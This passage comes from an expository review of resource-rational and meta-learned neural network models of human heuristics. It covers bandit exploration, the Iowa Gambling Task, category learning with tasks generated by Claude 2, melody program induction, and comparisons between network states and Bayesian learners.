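The second group of reanalyses concerns tasks in which people learn from the outcomes of their choices. In a bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Choosing the machine that has paid best so far uses what the person knows, while trying another risks a lower payoff now but may reveal a better machine. The optimal strategy must account for how each possible payoff would change later choices, and it is intractable to compute except in special cases.

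Researchers have therefore proposed simpler strategies. Suppose that after a few tries, someone believes machine A pays 5 on average, give or take 1, and machine B pays 3, give or take 4. These are posterior means and standard deviations, like those of the biologist who measured insects. The strategies differ in how they use them:

- Boltzmann exploration looks only at the difference in estimated payoff, here 2 in favour of A. The bigger the difference, the more often the person picks A, but there is always some chance of picking B.
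- An upper confidence bound (UCB) strategy adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. With a bonus equal to one standard deviation, A scores 6 and B scores 7, so the person leans toward B because there is more to learn about it.
- Thompson sampling draws a random value from the belief about each machine and picks the machine with the higher value. When the beliefs are vague, the draws vary a lot and the choices are more random.

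Gershman combined all three in one formula in 2018:

p(A) = Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V/TU)

V is the difference in estimated payoff (2), RU is the difference in uncertainty (1 − 4 = −3), and TU is the total uncertainty (√(1 + 16), about 4.1). As before, Φ turns a number into a probability. The weights show how much someone relies on each strategy.

| Strategy | Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Chance of choosing A |
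|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.5, 0, 0 | 84% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 31% |
| Thompson sampling | 0, 0, 1 | 69% |

The values of 0.5 are made up for the example. A weight of 1 on V/TU gives Thompson sampling. Psychologists call UCB directed exploration, because it favors the less familiar option, and the other two random exploration. Gershman fitted the formula to data from 44 people, who each played 20 two-machine games of ten choices, and found that they used a mixture of directed and random exploration.

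### Limited networks and the exploration data

In the study mentioned earlier, Binz and Endres trained recurrent networks to play Gershman's games. Each network received its previous choices and payoffs and learned to earn as much as possible over the ten choices, with a penalty on its description length. They used six penalty levels, expressed as amounts of assumed experience from 256 to 8,192.

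Networks with the least assumed experience mostly followed the estimated payoffs, and the others moved gradually toward the strategy of an unpenalised network. When Binz and Endres compared these networks with 44 people, they found very strong evidence for the networks over a strategy based only on estimated payoffs in 42 cases. The networks also did better overall than Thompson sampling or UCB alone. Measured as twice the logarithm of the odds, the difference was 5,391 against UCB but only 73 against Thompson sampling. Spread over 8,800 choices, a difference of 73 means that the networks gave people's choices probabilities about 0.4 percent higher than Thompson sampling did, so the two are nearly indistinguishable for a typical choice.

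Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, improved the method and applied it to the same data. They set target description lengths from 1 to 10,000 nats (one nat is about 1.4 bits) and let β adjust during training until each network met its target. They then fitted Gershman's formula to the networks' choices, as if the networks were participants.

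At description lengths up to about 100 nats, the networks behaved like noisy Boltzmann explorers. Above 100 nats Thompson sampling became increasingly important, and from about 1,000 nats UCB also made a small contribution. This order makes sense because following average payoffs requires less computation than also tracking uncertainty. It also offers a reason for the individual differences that Gershman's formula describes but does not explain, which is that people may explore differently because they differ in how complicated a procedure they can run.

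The limited networks fitted people better than the alternatives, with a Bayesian information criterion of 5,563 (lower is better) against 6,159 for the next best model, Gershman's combined formula. They were the best model for 32 of the 44 people. Binz and Schulz also tested a network with no limit, which fitted worse than the limited ones. The person-by-person comparison in the alien experiments had no such network, so this is better evidence for a limit than the first two alien experiments provide. A later comparison with networks trained on other environments is also needed, however.

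Part of the limited networks' advantage comes from the penalty for extra parameters. The networks have two fitted parameters, the description length and a rate of random slips, while the combined formula has three weights. If the totals are sums of the individual participants' scores, the extra parameter accounts for about 233 of the 596 points. The remaining difference means that the networks typically give people's actual choices a probability of about 75 percent, compared with 73 percent for the formula. The networks also fit better under a different criterion that penalizes parameters less.

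### Brain lesions and the Iowa Gambling Task

If description length represents a mental resource, people with fewer resources should behave like networks with shorter descriptions. Binz and Schulz couldn't assign people a description length, so they looked for groups whose resources plausibly differ.

One such group is patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain. In 1994 Bechara and colleagues gave these patients the Iowa Gambling Task, which consists of 100 choices among four options. Two options pay 100 every time but carry occasional penalties that average 125 per choice, so they lose 25 per choice overall. The other two pay 50 with penalties that average 25, so they gain 25. Healthy people learn to choose the winning options. The patients kept choosing the losing ones more than half the time, even after many choices.

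The Iowa task is a single game, so Binz and Schulz made up a distribution of games to train on, with random payments, penalties and chances of a penalty. Long networks trained on these games mostly chose the safer options in the Iowa task, and sufficiently short ones mostly chose the risky options. Binz and Schulz attribute this to the payments being the same every time and easy to learn, while the penalties are irregular. One of the losing options, for example, has no penalty in nine choices out of ten and a penalty of 1,250 in the other. A network with little capacity learns about the payments and ignores the penalties, so it prefers the options that pay 100 to those that pay 50.

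This explains why the patients did worse than chance, which a general increase in random errors would not. But Binz and Schulz compared the overall pattern for two example networks and did not fit the model to individual patients. The patients also presumably learned to make decisions with a healthy brain and later lost part of it, whereas the short networks learned under a tight limit from the start and so could find the best simple strategy. Damage to a trained network might have quite different effects. The simulation therefore shows that a limit on description length is enough to produce the patients' behaviour, but not whether the lesion imposed such a limit.

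### Exploration in adolescence

Somerville and colleagues studied 147 people between the ages of 12 and 28, each of whom played 160 two-machine games. The experimenters fixed the first four choices in every game, and the player then had either one or six free choices. Exploring has no benefit when only one choice is left, so any extra exploration in the longer games is strategic.

The fixed choices separated the two kinds of exploration. In some games the player had seen one machine once and the other three times, and choosing the less familiar one counted as directed exploration. In others the player had seen each machine twice, and choosing the one that looked worse counted as random exploration. Strategic directed exploration increased with age, while strategic random exploration stayed the same.

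Binz and Schulz trained networks with description lengths from 100 to 10,000 nats on the same games and found the same pattern, with description length in place of age. Networks with longer descriptions used more strategic directed exploration, while strategic random exploration did not change with description length (p = 0.89). The match is fairly specific, because both would be expected to increase if everything improved with capacity.

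The match is incomplete. The effect of length on strategic directed exploration was only about half as large as the effect of age. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expected noisier payoffs than they got, so they retrained the networks with 50 percent more noise, which closed only part of the gap. People of all ages also explored randomly more often than the networks did. The researchers think they could fix this by adding random slips to the model.

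The results don't show whether the change is in the brain's capacity. Description length can also be interpreted as the amount of experience a learner has had, and a 20-year-old has had more experience than a 12-year-old. Capacity, experience and much else change together during adolescence, so comparing age groups cannot separate the two interpretations.

A limit on planning may also explain how people explore. In *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, Godara and Alemán (2024) study choices between machines that either pay out or don't. Their model plans by building a tree of possible future wins and losses, with a fixed penalty for each step it adds. Even with two machines and ten choices, there are 1,001 possible records of wins and losses. Godara and Alemán prove that the best policy plans further only if doing so will change the next choice. They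 report that the model reproduces several known effects of cognitive load and other constraints on human exploration. Because the model limits the work done on each decision, it makes direct predictions about time pressure, unlike BMI-style networks. Binz and Schulz agree that people face limits on computation time and short-term memory as well as on description length, and they would like one model that includes all three.

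### Is a fitted capacity a measured one?

In these studies, capacity is always a number that the researchers chose or adjusted. Binz and Schulz tried many combinations of description length and slip rate for each person and kept the one that made the person's choices most probable. The chosen description length is that of the network that behaves most like the person. It would measure the person's capacity only if the rest of the model were right, including the training games, the architecture and the assumption that people differ only in capacity and random slips. For example, if someone explores very little because they are bored, the procedure will assign them a short description.

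The number of hidden units is even further from a measurement of a person's limits. Dasgupta did not fit it to people and warns against comparing it with the number of real neurons, which receive noisier and much less conveniently arranged information. No one can convert hidden units into nats either. A person with conservative probability judgments and Boltzmann-like exploration might have one underlying limit or two unrelated ones.

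In Binz and Endres's fits, nine people were best described by an assumed experience of 512, nine by 1,024, twenty by 4,096 and six by 8,192, but nobody by 2,048. If people vary smoothly in capacity, some should fall at 2,048, and the researchers could not explain why none did. The gap may be an accident of how the networks at that level trained, in which case the fitted values for other people partly reflect such accidents too.

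The reanalyzed exploration data count heavily against a strategy that uses only estimated payoffs, and against UCB alone. The urn data rule out any explanation in which people always underweight base rates or always underweight evidence. But the researchers already knew the results when they built their simulations, and they could choose the number of hidden units, the invented training games and the comparison models. The exception is the urn experiment with 201 people, where the prediction came before the data.

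One test would be to estimate a person's capacity in one task and use it to predict their behaviour in another, without further adjustment. None of these studies did this, and the bandit games, the gambling task and the adolescent study all had different participants. Another test is to change the rewards. Dasgupta notes that if people could devote more capacity to a question when it matters, paying them for accuracy should reduce their errors. Experiments have found that payment has little effect on base-rate neglect, and traders with a lot of money at stake make similar errors. A fixed limit would explain this, but so would people not knowing they are making a mistake.

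## Model comparisons: is it the limit or the learned environment?

Limited networks fit human choices well, but this doesn't prove that people use heuristics because of a limit. A network may rely on one cue because it lacks the capacity to use more, or because its training tasks reward using only one. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who helped develop BMI, have since helped build a rival model that has no limit and explains human behaviour by the training tasks alone.

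### A limit and a prior with the same effect

The biologist's insect example shows how hard the two explanations are to tell apart. The ideal learner gives her three measurements 87 percent of the weight and guesses 13.8 centimetres. A colleague who guessed only 11.9 centimetres would be giving them 43 percent.

He may have a different prior. If he thinks species hardly differ, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, then 11.9 is the right answer for him. Or he may have the correct prior but find it costly to revise his beliefs. Binz and colleagues mention models of this second sort, which trade accuracy against the work of turning a prior into a posterior. For the insects, both explanations fit into one formula:

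weight on the measurements = n τ² / (n τ² + c σ²)

In this formula, n is the number of specimens, τ is the standard deviation of the species' means, σ is the variation within a species (2 centimetres), and c is the penalty for revising a belief. Setting c = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference. The weight is 43 percent both with the correct prior and c = 9, where it is 27 / (27 + 36), and with the narrow prior and c = 1, where it is 3 / (3 + 4).

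Multiplying the penalty for revision by nine always has the same effect on best guesses as dividing the prior's variance by nine, so the two versions of the colleague would still agree after ten specimens or a hundred. They differ only in confidence. The one with the larger penalty would forecast the next insect's size with a standard deviation of 3.0 centimetres, and the one with the narrow prior with 2.1. An experiment that records only best guesses could never tell them apart.

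BMI penalizes the network's weights, so the match between penalty and prior is not exact, but the ambiguity is similar. The β that best fits a person depends on the tasks the modeller used for training. If people come to an experiment expecting different kinds of tasks, the fitted β may partly reflect that difference.

### Training tasks written by a language model

To explain behaviour by the environment, modellers need to know what that environment is like, but nobody has a list of the problems people face in life. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, had a language model generate one. They reasoned that a model trained on a vast amount of human text has learned how quantities in the world tend to be related.

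The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to create tasks in two steps. It first generated names for features and categories, such as sodium, fat and protein as the features of "healthy" and "unhealthy" foods. It then listed examples with numbers, such as "250, 15, 20, healthy". This produced about 10,000 tasks each for three, four and six features. The researchers kept only the numbers and shuffled the order of the features, so the network's training data contained no words like "sodium".

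That network is a very small version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It receives the examples of a task one at a time and predicts each one's category from the earlier examples. Training minimises only the prediction loss, with no penalty on description length and no deliberate limit on the number of units. By the argument of Ortega and colleagues, the network should therefore approach the Bayesian learner for the environment that Claude 2 generated. Jagadish and colleagues call the model ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

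They compared the tasks Claude 2 generated with 28 real classification problems from a public collection. A simple statistical classifier levelled off at about 75 percent correct on both sets, but reached almost 100 percent on the artificial tasks that researchers usually invent. Features were correlated in the real problems, less so in Claude 2's, and not at all in the invented ones. The Gini coefficient of the feature weights was 0.45 for the real problems, 0.38 for Claude 2's and 0.32 for the invented ones. Claude 2's tasks are thus more realistic than the invented ones, but in feature correlation and Gini coefficient they fall about halfway between invented and real.

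### Category learning

The first test was an experiment that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. People learn to sort eight shapes, which differ in size, form and colour, into two categories defined in one of six ways. In Type 1, a single feature determines the category, so all black shapes might belong together. Type 2 depends on a combination of two features, such as black triangles and white squares in one category and the remaining shapes in the other. Types 3 to 5 have a rule with exceptions, and in Type 6 people have to memorise every item.

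The table gives average error rates in percent. The human figures come from a replication with 120 people. MI is again a network without a limit, here trained on invented categories that a straight line can separate. Anderson's 1991 rational model of categorisation is a Bayesian model that sorts items into clusters and has a hand-written prior.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
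|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| ERMI | 5.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| MI | 6.9 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.3 | 28.8 | 42.0 |
| Rational model | 13.3 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 33.6 |

ERMI comes much closer to people than MI does. But MI was bound to do poorly on Type 2, because it was trained only on categories that a straight line can separate, and the Type 2 categories can't be separated that way. ERMI also doesn't reproduce the human order of difficulty. People find Type 2 clearly easier than Types 3 to 5, whereas for ERMI the four are nearly equal in difficulty and Type 2 is slightly the hardest.

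Jagadish and colleagues compared eight models on the choices of 96 adults who had learned Types 1 to 4. These were ERMI, MI, the rational model, a network trained on invented categories with curved boundaries, and four standard psychological models based on remembered examples, category averages, rules, and rules with exceptions. ERMI best described an estimated 43 percent of the population and the rational model 41 percent, with a standard error of 5 points, so the two are tied. The rational model may have had an unfair advantage, because Jagadish and colleagues took its three settings from an earlier study and did not count them as fitted parameters. Still, the rational model's prior, which a psychologist wrote by hand in 1991, does about as well on these data as ERMI's training on 10,000 generated tasks.

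The second set of choices came from 60 people who sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories over 616 trials. ERMI was the best-fitting model for an estimated 32 percent of people, compared with 24 percent for the remembered-examples model and 20 percent for the rule model. Claude 2, given the tasks in words, fitted people worse than ERMI in both experiments.

The ERMI network learned much faster than people. On Shepard's tasks it stopped improving after four blocks of trials, while people went on improving until the end for most types. In another experiment it settled into a human-like pattern of generalising to new items after two blocks, while people needed 16 or more. Jagadish and colleagues think that limited computational resources could close at least part of this gap.

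The way they fit ERMI to individuals points to the same conclusion. They multiply the log-odds behind the network's predictions by a number fitted to each person, called the inverse temperature. (They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β that weights description length.) A value of 1 leaves the predictions as training produced them. For the nonsense words, the average fitted value was 0.09, which turns a prediction of 99 percent into one of 60 percent. ERMI therefore describes these people only after its predictions are moved most of the way toward 50 percent, and the learned environment doesn't explain why. The low value could reflect inattention, forgetting or a limit on capacity.

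### Curves and alien sports

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method to two more areas, with 15 experiments in total. In function learning, people see pairs of numbers and predict one from the other. About 75 percent of the relationships that Claude 2 wrote were straight lines, mostly rising ones that pass near zero.

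This prior reproduces a known human error. In a study by Kwantes and Neal, 14 people learned the line y = 2.2x + 30 from examples with x between 30 and 70. For smaller x they guessed too low, as if the line ran toward zero. ERMI made the same mistake, and its predictions were closer to people's than those of a network trained on a prior hand-written by Lucas and colleagues. ERMI also came closer to the curves that 177 people drew through scatter plots, with a squared error of 0.017 against 0.026 inside the range of the data and 0.022 against 0.042 outside it. The researchers fitted no parameters to human data in these comparisons. So a systematic human error can arise from expecting the experiment to resemble the world, without any limit on capacity.

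The 2025 paper also returns to the alien contests. Jagadish and colleagues had Claude 2 generate roughly 7,000 tasks for each of the three conditions. They asked it for features in order of importance in the ranking condition, for features where higher values go with higher outcomes in the direction condition, and for neither in the third. They then trained a separate network on each set, again with no limit.

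Asking Claude 2 for a ranking or a direction only moderately changed the tasks it generated. The first feature was the most important in 52 percent of the ranking tasks and 44 percent of the tasks without instructions. Features pointed in the positive direction 92 percent of the time in the direction tasks and 79 percent of the time without instructions, so more of a feature was usually better even when the prompt didn't ask for that.

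At the tenth choice, the Gini coefficients of the networks' weights averaged 0.34 for ranking, 0.07 for direction and 0.18 for neither. Jagadish and colleagues conclude that ERMI uses the same heuristics as people, including one-reason decisions in the ranking condition. The order of the three averages fits that conclusion, and 0.07 is close to equal weighting. But with four cues, the single-cue rule has a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Weights of 1.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a coefficient of about 0.33, yet they use all four cues and give the best one only half of the total weight. A network that averages 0.34 is therefore combining the cues and giving the first one more weight.

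ERMI's results fit the simulations of Binz and colleagues, in which only the limited network kept to one cue. The results of the 2025 paper's own MI network, which showed the same order across the three conditions, fit them too. The environment seems to determine which heuristic a network leans toward, but a network still seems to need a limit to follow the single-cue rule completely.

The comparison with human choices covers only the third alien experiment, in which participants knew neither the ranking nor the directions. ERMI was the best-fitting model for an estimated 73 percent of people when there were two attributes and 63 percent when there were four. The other models were the single-cue rule, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network and MI. The comparison left out BMI with its resource limit, so it doesn't show whether a realistic environment makes the limit unnecessary. The researchers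 also didn't refit the first two experiments, in which people used the two heuristics.

However, ERMI beat MI even though MI had trained on tasks drawn in the same way as those in the experiment, so people apparently did not behave like learners who knew how the tasks were made. This suggests another reading of an earlier result, that BMI beat the ideal observer mainly on people's judgments of whether a high value is good or bad. In BMI, errors in these judgments come from a limit. But a person who assumes that more is usually better, as it is for 79 percent of the features in Claude 2's tasks, would also misjudge many attributes, because half of those in the experiment point the other way.

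### Adding a limit to the realistic environment

Jagadish and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that their models largely ignore cognitive constraints. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2025) add one in *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning*, where they keep the tasks from the language model but limit the network's capacity. They argue that most earlier work studied the two blades of Simon's scissors, the environment and the mind's limits, one at a time.

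The researchers report that the bounded model (BERMI) explains people's choices better than eight other models in two category-learning experiments, and that it captures learning difficulty and learning speed much better. The unlimited version had fallen short on speed, so this is some evidence that both the limit and the learned environment matter. The evidence is thin so far because the work is a one-page conference abstract that gives no fit statistics and does not say how the researchers bounded the capacity. A limit that slows learning would also compare well with a model that learns too fast, even if it were the wrong limit.

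### What the wider programme claims

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*), Binz and colleagues make the general case for models like BMI and ERMI. They argue that meta-learning gets around intractable inference and unknown priors, makes an algorithm's complexity easy to vary, and lets modellers build findings about the brain into the network's architecture.

Unknown priors matter most for the environment. Leonard Savage distinguished small worlds, in which all the options, consequences and probabilities are known, from large worlds, in which they aren't. Critics of Bayesian models, among them Brighton and Gigerenzer, say that hardly any problem of interest to psychologists is a small world. Lucas and colleagues, for example, had to assume that people expect 98.8 percent of functions to be linear, 1.1 percent quadratic and 0.1 percent of other shapes. The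 assumption worked well, but Binz and colleagues find it hard to justify because nobody has counted how often each kind of function occurs. Meta-learning doesn't require such an assumption because it needs only samples from the environment.

However, the result can still depend on which samples the researchers choose. When Jagadish and colleagues generated tasks with GPT-4 instead of Claude 2, the tasks tended to follow simple rules, such as putting an item in one category if its first two features add up to more than the third. A small set of these tasks resembled the invented ones on which they had trained MI. They chose Claude 2 because its tasks were more varied. Yet if two language models generate different kinds of tasks, neither set can simply be taken to represent the human environment. The 2024 paper also notes that the generated tasks are centred on the United States and the West.

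Kumar and colleagues used a sampling procedure to draw tasks from participants' own expectations, then trained networks on them. This measures the prior more directly, but the expectations of people with limited resources may already reflect those limits. The same may be true of tasks written by a language model that learned from human text. Jagadish and colleagues concede that the constraints on human thinking may be implicit in their training data. If so, an unlimited network trained on those tasks could behave like a limited one, and its success would not be evidence against a limit in people.

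Another worry is that the framework is too flexible. A modeller can change the training tasks, the size of the network, the penalty on its weights and its architecture, and some combination will probably reproduce almost any behaviour. Binz and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength. In their account of rational analysis, researchers state their assumptions, derive the best behaviour, compare it with people and revise the assumptions if necessary. Meta-learning makes revision easier because researchers only have to change the tasks and train again, rather than derive a new optimal solution as they would for a hand-written Bayesian model. But this also makes it easier to arrive at a good fit by trial and error. The best protection is to predict new data before collecting them, as Dasgupta and colleagues did with their urns.

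Training tasks don't always produce human behaviour, even with many settings to adjust. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people and networks uncovered red tiles hidden in a grid. People did better when the tiles followed a simple structured pattern, but networks did worse, even when they had trained only on structured grids. Also training the networks to reproduce people's descriptions of the patterns made them behave more like people. So besides the environment and the capacity, the learner's architecture and the form in which it receives experience also matter, and a fitted β could reflect a mismatch in either of these last two.

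A third difficulty is that a trained network is hard to interpret, because its prior is spread over thousands of weights instead of written in a formula, as a Bayesian model's is. Jagadish and colleagues answer that researchers can run psychological experiments on the finished model and can analyze its training tasks, unlike the vast text behind a language model. By analyzing the tasks, they found that most of Claude 2's functions are rising lines. But this analysis doesn't show which properties of the tasks the network uses. They accept that finding this out still takes statistical work, and they propose varying one task property at a time.

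### Limits on programs instead of networks

Researchers who want a readable model can build it from symbols. In this approach, the mind represents what it learns as short programs made of reusable parts. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to melodies in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* and give the learner explicit resource limits.

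Their model stores a melody as a program. "Rise three steps from D", for example, means D, E, F, G. The memory limit works like the penalty in BMI, since the learner minimises the number of wrong notes plus β times the length of the program. Two budgets also limit computation. The search budget determines how many candidate programs the learner can consider, and the backtracking budget determines how far back it can revise an earlier decision. A learner that hears D, E, F, B may at first settle for "rise three steps from D" and accept one wrong note. If more Bs follow, a learner with a large enough backtracking budget can replace the program with a rise followed by a repeated B.

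The model also keeps two libraries of programs that have proved useful, one for the current melody and one for all melodies. Reusing a stored program takes only a short pointer, so the program is easy to find and adds little length. The effect of the limit therefore depends on experience, since a penalty on length that strongly constrains someone new to a pattern hardly constrains someone who has it in their library. The order of experience matters too, because what someone learns first affects which later melodies they can encode with short programs.

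In simulations, the model had a lower total of errors and length than four alternatives, both on the melodies it had learned from and on new ones. Two of the alternatives stored only repetitions or chunks of notes, one had a fixed grammar without a library, and one had a single library. Raising β from 1 to 10 eliminated the advantage over the single-library model. In an online experiment, people's recall errors tended to simplify the melodies, and people slowed down where the model placed a boundary between programs. The model with two libraries also gave the best account of individual differences in recall and in how people continued a melody.

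This approach helps with the question of limit or environment because it separates memory from computation, which description length and hidden units tend to mix, and because a reader can inspect every program and library. However, the researchers supplied the building blocks, including the operations for rising and repeating, so they chose part of the prior. Their evidence also concerns sequences, not choices between options. A program model of the alien contests would need building blocks such as "compare the first cue" and "add up the cues", and whoever chose them would largely decide which heuristics the model could find.

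### Varying both at once

The insect example shows how to separate the two causes. Suppose both versions of the colleague move to a region where species vary more, with a standard deviation of 6, and see enough species to learn this. The one who only had the wrong prior now has the right one, and gives three measurements 96 percent of the weight. The one for whom revision takes effort gives them 75 percent. Their predictions were identical before the move, but now differ because the environment has changed while the limit has stayed the same.

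An experimenter could test the two explanations in people by crossing two manipulations. Half the participants would practise on tasks in which one cue dominates and half on tasks in which the cues matter about equally, and all would then do the same test tasks, with and without a memory load. The type of practice should shift people's strategies if heuristics reflect the learned environment, and the load should shift them if heuristics reflect a limit, provided it taxes the right resource. The practice would have to be long, because the 80 trials in the urn experiment shifted people much less than they shifted networks.

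Modellers could do the same with networks by training them in both environments, invented and generated, at each of BMI's seven values of β, and fitting all of them to the same people. For the three alien conditions this comes to 42 networks, and both the human choices and the generated tasks are publicly available. If people's best-fitting β stayed positive in both environments, that would favour a limit. If it fell to zero in the generated environment, the limit in BMI would have been making up for unrealistic training. The networks would all need the same architecture, since BMI is a recurrent network and ERMI a transformer. Each should also have an inverse temperature, because otherwise β has to account for random errors as well as simple strategies.

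The existing studies cover only parts of this grid.

| Model | Training environment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | Invented tasks, one kind per experiment | Seven prices, including zero |
| ERMI | Generated tasks, compared with invented ones | No limit |
| BERMI | Generated tasks | Limited |
| Dasgupta's urn networks | Two mixes of questions | Small networks only |
| Melody programs | Libraries that grow with experience | Memory and computation limits varied in simulations |

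None of these studies varies the networks' training environment and capacity independently and then fits the networks to the same people's use of heuristics. BERMI comes closest because it has a counterpart without a capacity limit, ERMI, but it concerns categorization rather than choices between options.

The existing alien data allow a smaller test. A network with a limit, trained on tasks in which attributes are as often bad as good, should mistake bad attributes for good ones as often as the reverse. A person who expects more of an attribute to be better should make mostly the first kind of error. An analyst could count both kinds in the answers that participants gave after each task.

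## Looking inside the networks

Researchers have so far judged a network by whether it makes the same choices as people, but two systems can make the same choices by different computations. Suppose two programs predict the next flip of a coin with unknown bias. One keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, while the other stores the whole sequence and recounts it before each prediction. Their predictions are identical, but after 20 flips the counting program can be in 21 different states and the storing program in more than a million.

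Looking inside a network helps in studying heuristics because resource limits act on the computation behind a choice, and the choice shows only their effects. Someone who picks a film by its rating alone may never have learned how much the director matters, or may know this and ignore it. Only the first case saves storage. The two cases are hard to tell apart in people, but researchers can read every activation in a network.

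### Comparing trained networks with Bayesian learners

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik and colleagues asked whether networks that predict like a Bayesian learner also compute like one. They trained recurrent networks, without a resource penalty, on 14 tasks with known exact Bayesian solutions. Each task lasted 20 steps. Ten involved predicting outcomes such as coin flips or draws from a bell curve, and four were bandit tasks with two machines.

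They described each system as a state that summarises the past, a rule for updating the state, and a rule for turning it into an output. For the coin, the Bayesian learner's state is the two counts. System A simulates system B if every state of B can be translated into a state of A such that the two systems then go through matching states and give the same outputs. Two systems are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other.

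Activations in two systems never match exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a small extra network to translate one system's states into the other's and tested it on new episodes. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much a system's outputs changed when it ran from a translated state.

Translating the trained network's states into Bayesian ones worked well on both measures, but translating Bayesian states into network states gave noticeably wrong outputs in some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep distinctions that don't matter. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian learner is in the same state after both. The network may be in a different state after each, and a translation can't produce both from the single Bayesian state. Nothing in the training rewards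 merging them. The trained networks therefore fall somewhere between the counting program and the storing program, and Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the networks and the Bayesian learners are largely but not fully equivalent.

The states of untrained networks often translated into Bayesian states about as well as those of trained networks. A large recurrent network with random weights gives almost every history its own state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. Being able to read a quantity from a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it, and the test on outputs gives stronger evidence of use.

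In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on more kinds of task, including bandits whose payoffs change over time. The recurrent layers again kept more information than the Bayesian summary contains, even when the networks earned nearly the optimal reward. They matched the Bayesian summary more closely when the researchers trained one part of the network only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate part to choose actions. Training also penalized the predictive part for the amount of information it kept about the past, and removing this penalty made the match worse in most tasks.

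That result suggests that a limit can push a network toward the more economical computation, but it has to limit the right quantity. Kuo and colleagues penalised the information in the network's state, whereas BMI penalises its weights. A network with few connections could still be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

A strong enough limit should also rule out the Bayesian computation, because it leaves the network too few states to carry it out. Mikulik and colleagues note this possibility, and in one test they replaced the recurrent memory with a window of the last few observations. Short windows hurt performance badly, and a window as long as the episode restored it almost completely in some tasks but not others. The researchers compared these networks by performance and did not work out which strategies the networks had used instead. They write that the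 suboptimal solutions that meta-learning produces need further study, and BMI's heuristics are solutions of this kind.

### A network that pays for each step of thought

Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, studied the internal states of a network with a different limit. Besides ordinary actions, such as choosing an option, their recurrent network can take mental actions, such as recalling a memory or imagining a future step. A mental action leaves the world unchanged, returns a piece of information from a separate module, and incurs a fixed penalty. Training maximises the reward minus these penalties, so the network learns which mental action to take next and when to stop.

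Lieder and colleagues set up their choice among gambles in much the same way, but they wrote formulas for the decision-maker's beliefs and how those beliefs change, whereas Chen and colleagues' network has to learn how to represent its beliefs. Unlike BMI, this network can also compute for longer on harder problems.

| Task | What one mental action returns | Price | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
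| Choosing among two or three snacks | A noisy reading of one snack's value | 0.005, or 0.12 after switching snacks | Where people looked |
| Choosing between pictures worth 1 to 4 | A noisy reading of one picture's value | 0.07, or 0.1 after switching | Macaque brain recordings |
| Choosing between options worth 1 to 5 | A noisy reading of one option's value | 0.008, or 0.25 after switching | Macaque brain recordings |
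| Finding the best path through a tree of 11 states | The reward at one state and its links | 0.24 | Where people looked |
| Judging a route around a loop of nine objects | The features of one object | 0.02 | Human brain recordings |

Another look at a snack is useful only if it could change the choice, so the best strategy favours snacks whose value is still uncertain and snacks that are close to the best. Both people and the network tended to turn to whichever snack they had looked at less. With three snacks, both also looked at the worst one less and less over time. This fits the definition of a heuristic because it ignores part of the available information. But each snack has a single value instead of several cues, so the task cannot show whether the network would find the single-cue rule or equal weighting.

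Chen and colleagues could decode three things from the network's 48 units with near-perfect accuracy: the Bayesian estimate of each snack's value, the precision of that estimate, and which snack the network was considering. Given the results with untrained networks, this is weak evidence on its own, but the arrangement of the states is stronger evidence. With two snacks, one direction in the space of activations tracked the estimate for the left snack, another tracked the estimate for the right one, and a third tracked which snack the network was considering. Looking left and then right brought the network to roughly the same state as looking right and then left, so it had at least partly merged histories that the Bayesian learner treats as the same. Each further reading also moved the state less, as Bayes' rule requires. With the noise and the prior in this task, the first reading of a snack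 should move its estimate 28 percent of the way toward the reading, the second 22 percent and the third 18 percent.

The comparison with monkeys used recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in valuing options. In one study, activity there alternated between representing the values of the two pictures while the monkey decided. The network's activations alternated too. Both showed fewer switches when the chosen picture was worth more, and more switches when the rejected picture was worth more or the choice was wrong. This match is not very surprising, because the network can consider only one picture at a time and the researchers prevented it from choosing during the first 15 steps.

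In the other study, a match between the network and the monkey is harder to attribute to the design. When the monkey looked at the second option, the direction of activity that represented the first option's value rotated, and the second option's value was represented close to the first's previous direction. The network showed the same rotation, although its training only rewarded good choices and penalised mental actions.

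In the tree task, the network and people both looked mostly at states near the start and followed the paths with the highest rewards so far. Only people returned to the previous state on a path more often than chance. The researchers could also see how the network revised its plans. In standard planning, the value of a state is its own reward plus the value of the best state that follows it. If a state has a reward of 2 and the two states that can follow it have values of −4 and −8, its value is 2 − 4 = −2. The network learned an optimistic version that passes gains back along the path but not losses, which would leave the value in this example at 2. Chen and colleagues found that this had surprisingly little effect on behaviour, so a study of choices alone would probably have missed it.

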